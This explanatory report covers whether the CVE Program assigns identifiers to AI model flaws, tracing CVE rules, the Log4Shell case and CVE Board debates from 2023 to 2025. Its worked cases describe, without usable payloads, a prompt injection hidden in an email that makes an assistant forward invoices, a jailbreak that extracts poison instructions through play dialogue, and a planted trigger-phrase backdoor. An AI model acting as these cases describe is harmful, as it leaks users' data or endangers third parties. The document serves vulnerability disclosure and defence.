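# Whether CVE and other vulnerability databases accept AI model flaws

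## What does a CVE identifier do, and what is an AI model flaw?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known security vulnerabilities in software and hardware. Each vulnerability has an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, so that people who find, scan for or fix the same bug know they mean the same one. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, launched the list in 1999 and still maintains it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, sponsors the work, and a CVE Board with members from government, industry and MITRE sets the rules.

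Since 2023, the Board, companies in the CVE Program and outside researchers have argued over whether flaws in artificial intelligence (AI) models belong on the list. A model is the trained part of an AI system. It is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Some AI flaws are in the ordinary software around the model and look like any other bug. Others are in what the model has learned, and it is much less clear what an identifier for one of these would refer to.

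### Why CVE began

In the late 1990s, MITRE protected its network with scanners and intrusion detection systems from several vendors, and its staff could not easily tell when two of these tools had reported the same bug. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), the paper that proposed CVE, gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The flaw let an outsider access files by guessing an internal reference. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess", and a rival's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory from CERT, a computer emergency response centre, grouped it with other bugs under a title about patches for the SunOS operating system. Matching the three entries required someone who knew the subject and was willing to read all the descriptions. Counting flaws was also hard, because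 a search for NFS problems returned 20 hits in one database and 4 in another.

Before CVE, organisations used different names for the same vulnerability. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists the names that a dozen organisations used in 1998 for one bug in phf, a phone-book program for web servers. Cisco called it "HTTP–cgi-phf", while on the Bugtraq mailing list it was "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Buyers of security tools also had no way to compare products. Christey recalled in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) that a scanner with a claimed 400 checks covered about as many separate problems as one with a claimed 200.

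The solution was deliberately minimal, a list that would serve only as a "logical bridge" between databases and leave tool makers free to store whatever else they liked about a bug. Mann and Christey thought security people could list vulnerabilities before agreeing on how to classify them, just as chemists had a list of 33 elements more than eighty years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. To decide what should count as one entry, they proposed to follow the existing tools, whose makers already divided up the field in roughly similar ways. CVE opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries.

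A shared name helps only if people already mostly agree on what counts as one bug, and this matters for AI.

### From a report to a patch

A CVE entry in 1999 consisted of an identifier, a brief description and a reference to further information. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), today's CVE Record is a structured file with separate fields for the vendor, product, affected versions, type of weakness and impact, so that software can read it automatically.

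MITRE once wrote nearly all CVE entries itself. In 2016 the CVE Program began to hand the work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, often their own products. There were 24 CNAs that year and 408 by September 2024. If no CNA's scope covers a product, a CNA of last resort can assign the ID. MITRE, which fills that role for much of the list, prefers the supplier to make the request, but accepts one from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable and the claim meets the rules. In the first nine months of 2024, CNAs of last resort produced only 16% of new records. For most products, the maker is therefore the first to decide whether a reported flaw gets a CVE ID, as is an AI developer that becomes a CNA.

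Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a bug in Log4j, went through all of these stages in public. Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to log their activity, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature that let a log message trigger a lookup on an outside server. An attacker who could get a chosen piece of text into the log, for example by typing it into a form, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code.

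According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021 with a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. Apache is a CNA for its own projects, and it reserved an identifier on 26 November. (A reserved CVE ID has no public record, but the parties can use it among themselves while they prepare a fix.) Apache had planned to take a little longer, but on 9 December a security company posted about the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache therefore released a corrected version, 2.15.0, the next day and made the identifier public. Goers (2021), in *CVE-2021-44228*, announced the flaw to a security mailing list with the identifier at the start of the subject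 line.

Apache's CVE Program record, *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), lists the affected versions, credits Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba with finding the bug and links to dozens of advisories from other companies. CISA later added its own data to the record, including that attackers were exploiting the bug.

Records on the CVE List pass to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a record usually arrives within an hour of publication. If NIST chooses to work on it, analysts then tag the references, assign a weakness type, check or supply a severity score, and write a machine-readable list of the affected products. The change history in NIST's *CVE-2021-44228* shows analysts adding products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and others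 to the Log4Shell list over the following months. A scanner can compare such a list with what an organisation has installed and raise an alert under the CVE ID, and a patch tool can use the same ID to find the update.

Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. MITRE's *Log4shell and endemic vulnerabilities in open source libraries* (2022) explains that a bug in a shared library can turn up in new products months or years after a safe version exists, because its presence is hard to spot from outside. An identifier cannot repair a bug or find hidden copies of it, but it does distinguish one bug from another. Later that December, researchers found more bugs in Log4j, and Apache gave each its own number: CVE-2021-45046 (fixed in version 2.16.0), CVE-2021-45105 (fixed in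 2.17.0) and CVE-2021-44832 (fixed in 2.17.1). An administrator who had installed 2.15.0 could see exactly which problems remained.

Several schemes with similar initials appear in records like this one, and each does a different job.

| Scheme | What it covers | Entry for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability | CVE-2021-44228 |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A general type of error | CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data, and two others |
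| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | 10.0 |
| Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) | Affected products and versions | Apache Log4j, plus products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and others |

Thousands of unrelated bugs can share one CWE entry, so a list of weaknesses can include a type of AI flaw before anyone has decided whether a particular model's case deserves a CVE ID. A CVSS score measures severity, which is a separate matter. Log4Shell scored 10.0 because an attacker could exploit it over the network with little effort, without an account or any action by a user, and could then read, change or disable nearly everything on the machine.

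CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically added data only for bugs that are listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, affect software that the federal government uses, or affect software that meets a federal definition of "critical". Other records still appear in the NVD, but they may lack a severity score or product list unless the CNA or CISA has supplied one. A CVE ID for an AI flaw would therefore come with less information than it would have in 2021.

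### Four kinds of AI flaw

"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A vulnerability, in the CVE Program's sense, is roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what should be secret, altering what should not change, or stopping what should run. Many flaws can't be exploited in any of these ways.

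It was easy to assign Log4Shell a CVE ID because it came from a faulty piece of code, there was a version without that code, and attackers gained something by exploiting it. AI flaws that are less like ordinary software bugs have fewer of these features, and people disagree more about whether they should get CVE IDs.

CVE uncontroversially covers bugs in the software that loads, trains or serves a model. Libraries used to build and run models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, contain the same programming errors as other code. For example, a program might open a model file uploaded by a stranger and run commands hidden inside it. CWE-502 describes this type of mistake, which is also listed in the Log4Shell record, and developers fix it by releasing a new version of the program. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE reports on both libraries and treat the bugs as ordinary infrastructure problems.

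Prompt injection is harder to classify. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one run of text and cannot reliably separate them. In a prompt injection, the model treats some of that material as instructions, against the wishes of its user or operator. Suppose an AI office assistant can read and send email. A stranger sends its user an email with a line in white type telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This case has an attacker, a victim, and a product from a named vendor. But it is unclear which part is faulty, because the vendor could make the assistant ask before sending anything, or the model's developer could train the model to resist such lines better.

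Model-level flaws lie in the model's weights or behaviour, so they can follow the model into every application that uses it. The term covers several different kinds of problem. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to give instructions for making a poison, then provide them when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a model misjudges it. The classic case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Another is a malicious file padded with harmless text so that a malware detector passes it. In training-data extraction, a user gets a model to reproduce passages it memorised in training, which may include private or copyrighted text. An attacker backdoors a model by altering it during training so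 that a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, produces the behaviour the attacker wants, while the model otherwise behaves normally.

Some of these flaws are closer to Log4Shell than others. A backdoor in a published model looks much like tampered software, because there is a bad file that users can delete. Training-data extraction may expose secrets, which is a familiar kind of harm. Jailbreaks are harder to place, because the attacker defeats the developer's policy on what the model should say, and people disagree about whether that damages the product's integrity. The remedy is also less definite. Cattell and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a model or change its design, and that models lack a sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state.

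The failures furthest from the security tradition need no attacker. A hiring model may rank equally qualified women below men, or a chatbot may answer a lawyer's question with a court case that never took place. These failures, like jailbreaks, are behavioural flaws. They appear in what the model says or does, and there may be no line of code to point to. They can do serious harm, but they are also partly statistical, since everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns little from a report that the filter missed one email, or even thousands, but would benefit from knowing a simple way to get any message past it. Reports of bias are even harder to assess, because the person reporting it may have drawn an unrepresentative sample, and an outsider may be unable to tell. The researchers concluded that such flaws need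 their own disclosure process, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities.

### Bugs that AI finds or writes

The phrase "AI vulnerabilities" often refers to flaws that AI tools find in other software, rather than flaws in AI models. If an AI tool reads a web browser's source code and finds a memory error, the vulnerability is in the browser. The browser's maker assigns the CVE ID and the record names the browser, just as if a person had found the bug.

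Code that AI writes is slightly harder to classify. When a company ships an application with a security hole that a coding assistant wrote, the hole is still in the application. But the founders' letter in the CVE Program's anniversary report singles out "AI-coded vulnerabilities" as a new difficulty for CVE, and at an October 2024 workshop, the program's AI working group discussed whether a model that generates vulnerable code should itself get an identifier (CVE Program, 2024). Only the working group's question concerns a flaw in a model. A rising count of "AI vulnerabilities" may consist entirely of browser bugs, application bugs and errors in libraries such as PyTorch, all of which CVE could number before anyone asked about jailbreaks.

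## Do the CVE rules allow an identifier for a flaw in a model?

The CVE Program's rules allow an identifier for a flaw in an AI model if it meets the same definition as a flaw in any other product. No rule excludes models. Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends on the phrase "security policy", which the rules don't define, so CNAs have to use their own judgement.

The current text is version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026. It makes modest changes to version 4.0, a complete rewrite that the CVE Program began in 2022 and enforced from 8 August 2024. Some rule numbers have changed since version 4.0, so older commentary may cite the rule on AI, now 4.2.3, as 4.2.2.4. In the rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation, and MAY leaves the decision to the CNA.

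### The definition of a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ..." with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". After a semicolon, the definition continues with "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The wording doesn't make clear whether a flaw must fit both halves or only one. However, under rule 4.1.2, security impacts include an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, or "another violation of security policy", so a policy violation alone seems to be enough.

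A separate glossary defines "product", but the rules use the word broadly, for libraries, hardware, discontinued software and hosted services. CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available (4.2.10), and each record must identify at least one affected product by details such as its supplier, name, version or date (5.1.3). A model that anyone can download or a chatbot that anyone can log in to meets these conditions, but a model that a bank built for its own staff does not.

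Several narrower rules also affect AI flaws.

| Rule | Force | What the CNA should or should not do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | SHOULD | Agree with a supplier that finds a vulnerability in its own product |
| 4.1.2 | SHOULD NOT | Treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability |
| 4.1.6 | SHOULD NOT | Treat a way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability |
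| 4.1.7 | MUST NOT | Treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability |
| 4.1.8 | MAY | Treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious as a vulnerability |
| 4.2.3 | MUST NOT | Decide solely on the type of technology |
| 4.2.7 | SHOULD | Assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists |
| 4.2.18 | MUST NOT | Number vulnerabilities that someone created on purpose for education or research |
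| 4.4.3 | SHOULD | Assign a CVE ID if a good-faith effort produces no clear decision |

Under Rule 4.1.1, if a model's developer calls a jailbreak a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that, but they have no matching duty to accept the developer's denial that it is one.

The definition can also broaden over time. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new types of vulnerability when technology or attitudes change. The rule's examples include a 2020 CVE ID for a product that used a plain-text protocol. If CNAs come to agree about some other "Vulnerability-like" issue, the Program must consider updating its rules (4.4.4). A kind of AI flaw that CNAs reject today could therefore qualify in a few years.

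### Technology neutrality

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not treat the type of technology as "the sole basis for determining assignment". The rule's examples include artificial intelligence, machine learning and cloud services. Notes from the CVE Program's October 2024 workshop describe this as a change that opened assignment to any type of technology.

Rule 4.2.3 bars only one reason for refusing a CVE ID. An AI developer that is a CNA cannot refuse IDs for its models just because they are models, but it can still decline every jailbreak report it receives on the ground that jailbreaks have no security impact.

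### Hosted services and flaws that need no customer action

Many people use AI models only as online services that run on the developer's machines. For its first two decades, the CVE Program did not assign IDs to flaws in such services, according to *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* on Kris Yotam's wiki. For example, a bug in a webmail site got a CVE ID only if it was in underlying software that the public could obtain. An identifier is less useful for a hosted service because the provider fixes its own servers and customers have nothing to install.

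Version 4.0 of the rules allowed flaws in these services onto the list. Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. A serious flaw can therefore qualify even when customers don't need to do anything. The CNA decides what "significant harm" means, as the CVE Program confirmed when it announced the rules.

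In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services. One of these, CVE-2024-38139, required no customer action. Google had announced a similar practice by December, when the CVE Board (2024) discussed concerns that other CNAs might misunderstand their obligations.

A CVE record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if all the known affected products exist only as fully hosted services (5.1.11.1). A chatbot that runs only on its developer's website would get the tag, but a hosted model that the developer also offers for download would not. A record can identify a product by date, so a CNA can describe a flaw in a chatbot even if the developer updates the chatbot without announcing version numbers.

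A provider can still fix a flaw in a hosted service without disclosing it, because the rules only recommend disclosure. A CNA must not assign a CVE ID to a vulnerability it does not intend to disclose, unless the vulnerability is already public or likely to become public (4.2.5).

### When the developer declines

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has a "right of first refusal", meaning the first chance to assign a CVE ID or to decline (4.2.1). That CNA reports to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, and some Roots report to a top-level Root. MITRE is both a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort.

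The procedure after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. If a researcher has already posted a jailbreak online, a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists when the developer declines or fails to reply within 72 hours, or has documented in advance that it will not assign IDs to such flaws. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with suitable scope, to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

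If the flaw is still private and the developer concludes that it is not a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute process. If the developer accepts that it is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign it a CVE identifier, the researcher can go directly to a CNA of last resort. A researcher whose report the developer has rejected may therefore get a faster answer by publishing it, which is an awkward incentive when the report contains a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot.

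A developer can also lose its right of first refusal. Version 4.2.0 began requiring CNAs to offer a way to request a CVE ID without terms that restrict assignment or publication (3.2.4.2). A developer that accepted reports only under a secrecy agreement would probably not meet this requirement. Companies that are not CNAs have even less say, because the CVE Program does not contact them to offer first refusal.

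A supplier cannot veto a CVE ID. According to the CVE Program's workshop notes, the most a company can do to block one is decline to write the record, let someone else write it, and then dispute it. Anyone may dispute an assignment, the content of a record, or a decision on whether a vulnerability exists (4.6.1). Under the CVE Program's (2022) policy, a dispute starts with the CNA whose scope covers the record and moves up through its Roots. The Board approved an updated policy in July 2025, according to a newsletter that patchcontrol (2025) reposted.

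The CVE Board reviewed a case in which a vendor and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a report described a vulnerability. MITRE put the two in contact, and the disputing CNA eventually published a record. If a dispute continues after publication, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. In October, the CVE Board (2025) considered whether a panel should settle permanently disputed records. Some participants preferred to show both positions and let readers decide.

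### How many CVE IDs?

CNAs should give separate CVE IDs to flaws that a supplier could fix independently of each other (4.2.11), and a single ID if they are unsure (4.2.12). These rules are hard to apply to jailbreaks, because one round of retraining may stop some wordings but not others.

Another question is how many CVE IDs to assign when one model is built into many products. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one ID (4.2.13). If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions, the number of IDs depends on whether there is a secure way to use them (4.2.14). If there is, each known insecure product gets its own ID; otherwise, one ID covers them all. A CNA that cannot tell should assign separate IDs. For a language model used in a hundred assistants, the CNA would have to decide whether anyone can use the model securely.

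### Case 1: a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot

A user gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions for making a poison by asking for them as dialogue in a play. The user then posts the prompt online and requests a CVE ID from the chatbot's developer, which is a CNA.

The chatbot is a publicly available product, the developer cannot refuse an identifier merely because the chatbot is AI or a hosted service, and the lack of a fix does not matter. But the prompt has not let the user read anyone's data, alter the developer's systems or stop the service. To show a security impact, the user has to argue that the refusal policy was a security policy and that the jailbreak violated it.

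There is a reasonable case for this. The definition includes implicit policies, and a developer that trains a model to withhold such instructions is plainly trying to stop hostile users from causing harm. The rule on physical attacks offers a parallel. CNAs should not normally treat a physical attack on a device as a vulnerability unless a specific security feature, claim or policy defends the device (4.1.4). For example, a product that deletes its data after several failed logins has a vulnerability if someone finds a way to prevent the deletion. A developer that advertises its chatbot's refusals as a safeguard has arguably made a similar claim.

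The opposing argument is that a refusal policy is not a security policy, because it limits what a product will generate rather than who may read, change or use something. A user who gets a chatbot to write an explicit story has not gained unauthorized access to anything. If every breach of a content policy counted as a breach of security policy, a chatbot that swore at a customer could qualify for a CVE ID.

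It seems more sensible to look at what each refusal protects. A chatbot that refuses to reveal another customer's conversation protects confidentiality, so its refusal looks like part of a security policy. A refusal to write explicit fiction doesn't look like part of one. The refusal to give poison instructions is somewhere in between, because it protects people, but those people are outside the system and may never have used it.

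The CVE Program's workshop notes leave the question open. According to the notes, a language model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy "could warrant a CVE assignment", but CVE IDs are not for poor responses. The notes also describe providers as generally not specific about what their models will not generate. It is hard to show that a model violated an unwritten policy. Developers also have some reason to stay vague, since a precise list of forbidden outputs would make it easier to assign CVE IDs to their models' failures.

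Even a CNA that accepted the refusal policy as a security policy would have to consider rule 4.1.6, under which a way around an "inherently imperfect" technique is not normally a vulnerability. Refusal training and prompt filters may be such techniques, since they stop many harmful requests and miss others, much as a malware detector misses some malware. A filter that skipped every prompt in capital letters would be an exception, because it would have a specific bug. A prompt that defeated nearly every refusal might also be an exception, because it would suggest that the technique was fundamentally ineffective, whereas one successful request for a play is much weaker evidence of this.

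The developer could therefore decline with some confidence. Because the prompt is public, a Root would then have to decide for itself, and might disagree. Rule 4.4.3 favours assignment when a CNA cannot decide, but it does not apply to a CNA that is sure that refusals are a matter of content policy. This jailbreak could receive a CVE ID, but nobody has a clear duty to issue one.

### Case 2: a downloadable model with a planted backdoor

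An attacker breaks into a developer's account on a model-sharing site and replaces the weights of a popular coding model. The model still works normally unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, which makes it write code with a security hole.

Rule 4.1.8 fits this case closely because it covers products modified to be malicious, such as by trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. The CNA has discretion, but it does not need to decide what a refusal policy is. The record can name the model and the dates when the bad file was available, and users can delete the file.

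The answer is less certain if the attacker poisoned the training data and the developer unknowingly released a backdoored model. This is still a supply chain compromise, but the CNA would have to accept that someone had "modified" a product before it was finished.

If the attacker had instead trained a malicious model from scratch and uploaded it under a new name, it would look more like general-purpose malicious code, for which CNAs must not assign CVE IDs. Rule 4.2.18 would exclude a backdoored model that a researcher published as a demonstration, just as it excludes the deliberate vulnerabilities in WebGoat, a web application made for teaching. A tampered copy of the popular model under a misspelt name is harder to place, because the attacker has not changed the original product.

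The CNA also needs reasonable evidence that the backdoor exists, which may be difficult to get without the trigger phrase. If the developer confirms the backdoor, other CNAs should accept the developer's finding.

Another problem is that people often train a downloaded model further on their own data and publish the result. These derivatives would share a CVE ID with the original if they shared its vulnerable code, but weights are not code in the usual sense, and further training changes them. A CNA that is unsure whether products share vulnerable code should assign them separate IDs, so one attack could produce many records.

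### Case 3: a prompt injection that leaks a user's mail

If an email assistant follows a hidden instruction in an attacker's message and forwards its user's invoices to the attacker, the user loses confidentiality and the attacker gains access. This meets the definition without any argument about refusals. An email service also has at least an implicit policy of keeping its users' mail from strangers.

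The vendor might argue that rule 4.1.6 applies because its filter for hidden instructions, like any such filter, is imperfect. But the rule would only mean that bypassing the filter was not a vulnerability. The stolen mail would still be a security impact. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group made a similar distinction early on. It regarded prompt injections that merely evade detection as generally ineligible, while those that expose personal data could qualify.

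GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a close precedent: CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record names GitLab as the affected product and gives the range of vulnerable versions.

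For the email assistant, the harder decision is which product to name. The assistant's vendor might blame the model. If the vendor and the model's developer are both CNAs, the vendor must notify the developer and let it decide first (4.2.16.6). The developer could then reply that the assistant should have asked the user before sending anything. NVIDIA similarly argues that developers must use the surrounding system to counter attacks that extract training data.

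Rule 4.2.14 favours naming the assistant. A confirmation step before sending mail to a new address would probably have prevented this theft. If that counts as a secure way to use the model, each assistant without one should get its own CVE ID. A CNA that is unsure whether any secure way exists should also give each assistant its own ID.

If the assistant is only a hosted service, the record needs the hosted-service tag. The vendor should publish a record if it thinks the flaw could cause significant harm. If the researcher has made the flaw public, the vendor should normally assign an ID regardless of the harm. If the vendor repairs its servers and neither the vendor nor the researcher discloses the flaw, it will not appear on the CVE List.

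## How has the CVE Program's position changed since 2023?

The CVE Board now accepts that a flaw in an AI model can deserve a CVE ID, which was much less clear in 2023. It has had more trouble deciding which flaws deserve one. A working group began working on that question in 2024 and had a draft guide by October 2025, but a search in October 2026 found no published version. In 2026, the Program's main public work on AI has been about the growing number of ordinary software bugs that AI tools find.

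Most of this history comes from notes of Board meetings. The notes are short and seldom name speakers, so a sentence in them may be one member's opinion. The Board approves rules and policy documents by vote, but none of the discussions described here ended in a vote on which AI flaws qualify.

### Two meetings in 2023

On 19 July 2023, the CVE Board discussed which AI flaws fell within the Program's scope, so that it could guide CNAs. The meeting notes give "a model training issue is not a vulnerability" as an example of the boundary, but don't explain the phrase. It could refer to a model that performs badly because its developer trained it on poor data, or to one whose training data an attacker tampered with. Today's rules would treat these cases very differently, because the first has no attacker and the second may be a supply chain compromise.

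Board members wanted the Program to tell the public what counts as a vulnerability in AI. One had been emailing with NVIDIA on the subject, and the Board decided to invite the company to explain its concern. Another member's company was about to publish a "bug bar" for AI, its criteria for which flaws to treat as security bugs and how seriously. When someone asked whether the Program should make a general statement or write something more formal, the answer was both, as it was doing for cloud services. The CNA rules were already under revision, with a draft due in late August, but members thought they needed more time "to get AI/ML [machine learning] right".

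Speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft briefed the CVE Board on 30 August. They divided an AI application into three layers: the model, the framework software that builds and runs it, and the application integration that connects it to users, data and other programs. They said developers could stop most attacks on machine learning at the integration layer, where an email assistant's confirmation step would be.

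The speakers also described "poisoning" as a vulnerability in the model layer. An attacker could introduce it while the developer was collecting data or training the model, or later, at inference, when the model is answering requests. This seems to conflict with the July example if "a model training issue" includes deliberate tampering, but not if it means only poor training. It is unclear from the notes which the Board meant.

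In the August discussion, Board members noted that CNAs could request a CVE ID for a vulnerability in AI under the existing rules, but suspected that many CNAs didn't know this. They cited an existing example, CVE-2019-20634, which concerns the cloning of a machine-learning model. The Board planned to add machine-learning examples to the revised rules and to publicise the point in other ways. In December, it discussed the Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures project, an outside effort to record flaws in language models.

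### The 2024 workshop

The Board's clearest statement about models came from a workshop in spring 2024. After VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management, Board members spent most of a day on AI. They sorted examples of AI "vulnerabilities" (the quotation marks are in the notes) into categories and discussed whether each deserved a CVE ID, using the draft of the new CNA rules, which they found helpful.

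According to the CVE Board's notes of 17 April, participants saw "no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. This rules out the argument that a model is the wrong kind of thing to have a CVE ID. The technology neutrality rule in the draft the Board was about to vote on has much the same effect.

The statement applies only to flaws that are already vulnerabilities, so it doesn't help a CNA decide whether a jailbreak is one. The examples might have helped more, since a CNA could have compared a new report with them, but the notes don't list them or describe how participants sorted them.

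One participant, who chaired a working group for CNAs, offered to draft a blog post on which AI flaws were in scope. By 12 June, a guest from VulnCon had written up the discussion, which included case studies of harm from AI security failures. CVE Board members asked how it related to the new rules and said that there are "different levels of AI". They wanted to publish something, perhaps a series of posts, and proposed a temporary working group. The CWE board had already launched its own AI group.

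On 10 July, the CVE Program (2024) reported that its AI group had published the first post and was working out "swim lanes" for the Program, meaning which AI problems CVE should handle and which it should leave to others. The Board's August notes describe the post as the start of a series on what was in and out of scope and where people should take other problems. Neither set of notes gives the post's title or conclusions. The group wanted to publish a second post, but told the Board in August that the post was not ready and needed the Board's help.

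### The working group's four topics

The AI group began as a couple of extra meetings after VulnCon, which turned into a regular meeting. The Board had not voted to create the group, although the Program's procedures required a vote. When a member asked about this at the meeting on 21 August 2024, the Board requested a charter to vote on and invited all its members to join the group.

By then the group was collecting cases that people had brought to CNAs. CNAs of last resort kept getting the same types of questions about AI, and the group hoped to base a policy on the answers. It described four topics to the CVE Board, and the later notes are clearer about how some of them were settled than others.

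| Topic | Question | Answer in the Program's notes |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Does a vulnerability in an AI product count? | Yes; the group called this "straightforward" |
| Output quality | Does poor output count? | No CVE IDs for poor LLM responses (October 2024) |
| Use outside the trained domain | If a company uses a medical model for business decisions and gets poor results, is that a vulnerability? | None in the group's later reports to the Board |
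| Versioning | How should a record identify a service that changes every day? | None specific to AI; members wanted to build on their work on cloud services |

The medical example seems easier than its place on the list suggests. The company has chosen the wrong product, and the CVE definition requires something that a person can exploit. The case becomes harder if an outsider notices the mistake. For example, a company might use the medical model to screen invoices, and a fraudster might discover that it approves any invoice containing the name of a drug. The company would then have a security problem, but the model's developer never offered it for that use. If the screening system is private to the company, the flaw also should not receive a CVE ID under the rules.

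Versioning is a more practical difficulty. The group pointed out that an attack might circulate publicly while the developer updates its service daily or more often. Even if a CVE Record identifies the service by date, the CNA has to find out when the flaw appeared and whether a later update removed it. With a hosted model, often only the developer can know this.

By the CNA workshop in October 2024, the group had a charter, a chair and regular meetings. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA and Scott Lawler, a Board member, said in an update there that progress so far had been mainly administrative. Their open questions were still very basic, and included what it means for a model to have a vulnerability and whether the spread of AI affected CVE assignment at all.

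They also asked about a model that works as intended but introduces a vulnerability, such as command injection, into the system around it. For example, a user asks an assistant to tidy up some files, and the model writes a suitable command that includes a file name chosen by an attacker. The application runs the command without checking the file name, so a second command that the attacker hid in the name also runs.

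The group's most definite conclusions, both relevant to jailbreaks, were that a poor response does not get a CVE ID but a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy could. These are easier to reconcile with each other than with the July 2023 example. A wrong answer caused by a model's training is a poor response, but if training causes the model to reveal another user's data, that may violate a security policy, and being caused by training would not disqualify the flaw.

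According to the CVE Program's notes, showing that a model is at fault for writing vulnerable code "may require statistical methods", because models can write both secure and insecure code. One working attack is normally enough to show that an ordinary program has a vulnerability, but one insecure function from a coding model shows very little, since a person might have written the same one. A researcher would need to collect many samples, and somebody would have to decide what rate of insecure code is too high, because the notes don't suggest one.

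The group also asked whether a CNA should be able to assign an ID for "unintended access to reasoning", which presumably means that a user can read reasoning that the model's developer meant to hide. This is closer to the traditional idea of a vulnerability, because someone has received information they were not supposed to have. The group raised the question in connection with CWE-1426, the weakness type for failing to check a generative model's output properly, but its notes don't record an answer.

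### Pressure to set limits

In December 2024, a member told the CVE Board that it urgently needed to define "guardrails" for AI vulnerabilities. The member warned that outside organisations, which the notes don't name, might otherwise shape the scope of CVE in AI and produce inconsistent results. Inconsistency could also come from inside the Program, because each CNA applies the definition for itself. Two AI developers could reasonably reach different decisions about similar jailbreaks.

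The working group had grown to 30 members by then, though attendance varied. It had prepared a survey asking what the wider community considered "CVE-able" in AI, and it was reviewing new AI-related CWE entries. A guest had spoken to the group about ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Board asked the Program's Secretariat to discuss a timeline with the group's chair so that the group could report its findings and recommendations at the first meeting in January.

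On 8 January 2025, the group was still drafting a document for the CVE Board to review. Once members agreed on it, the document would guide what the Program told CNAs. The minutes include no survey results. Members broadly agreed to publish a blog post on the group's findings and wanted to involve more kinds of people, including participants in other time zones. They also hoped that sharing ideas early would keep the formal guidance from surprising anyone.

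This was a sensible way to write guidance that hundreds of CNAs would have to apply, but it was slow. During the consultation, which was the period the December warning was about, CNAs still had to decide on reports about AI using only the general rules.

### The draft playbook

The group presented a draft "playbook" to the CVE Board on 1 October 2025, about eighteen months after the workshop in Raleigh. It aimed to clarify, for organisations that release products containing AI, when a flaw should get a CVE ID. It concentrated on issues such as prompt injection and model deserialisation bugs, an uncontroversial category in which opening a model file runs hidden code.

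In 2025, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA and Microsoft had told the Board something similar in 2023, but their claim was about where to defend against attacks, not where the problems originate. An application may be the best place to stop an attack even if the model is what failed, just as a firewall can block an attack on a faulty web server. If a CNA follows the group's statement, the CVE Record for a prompt injection will usually name the application.

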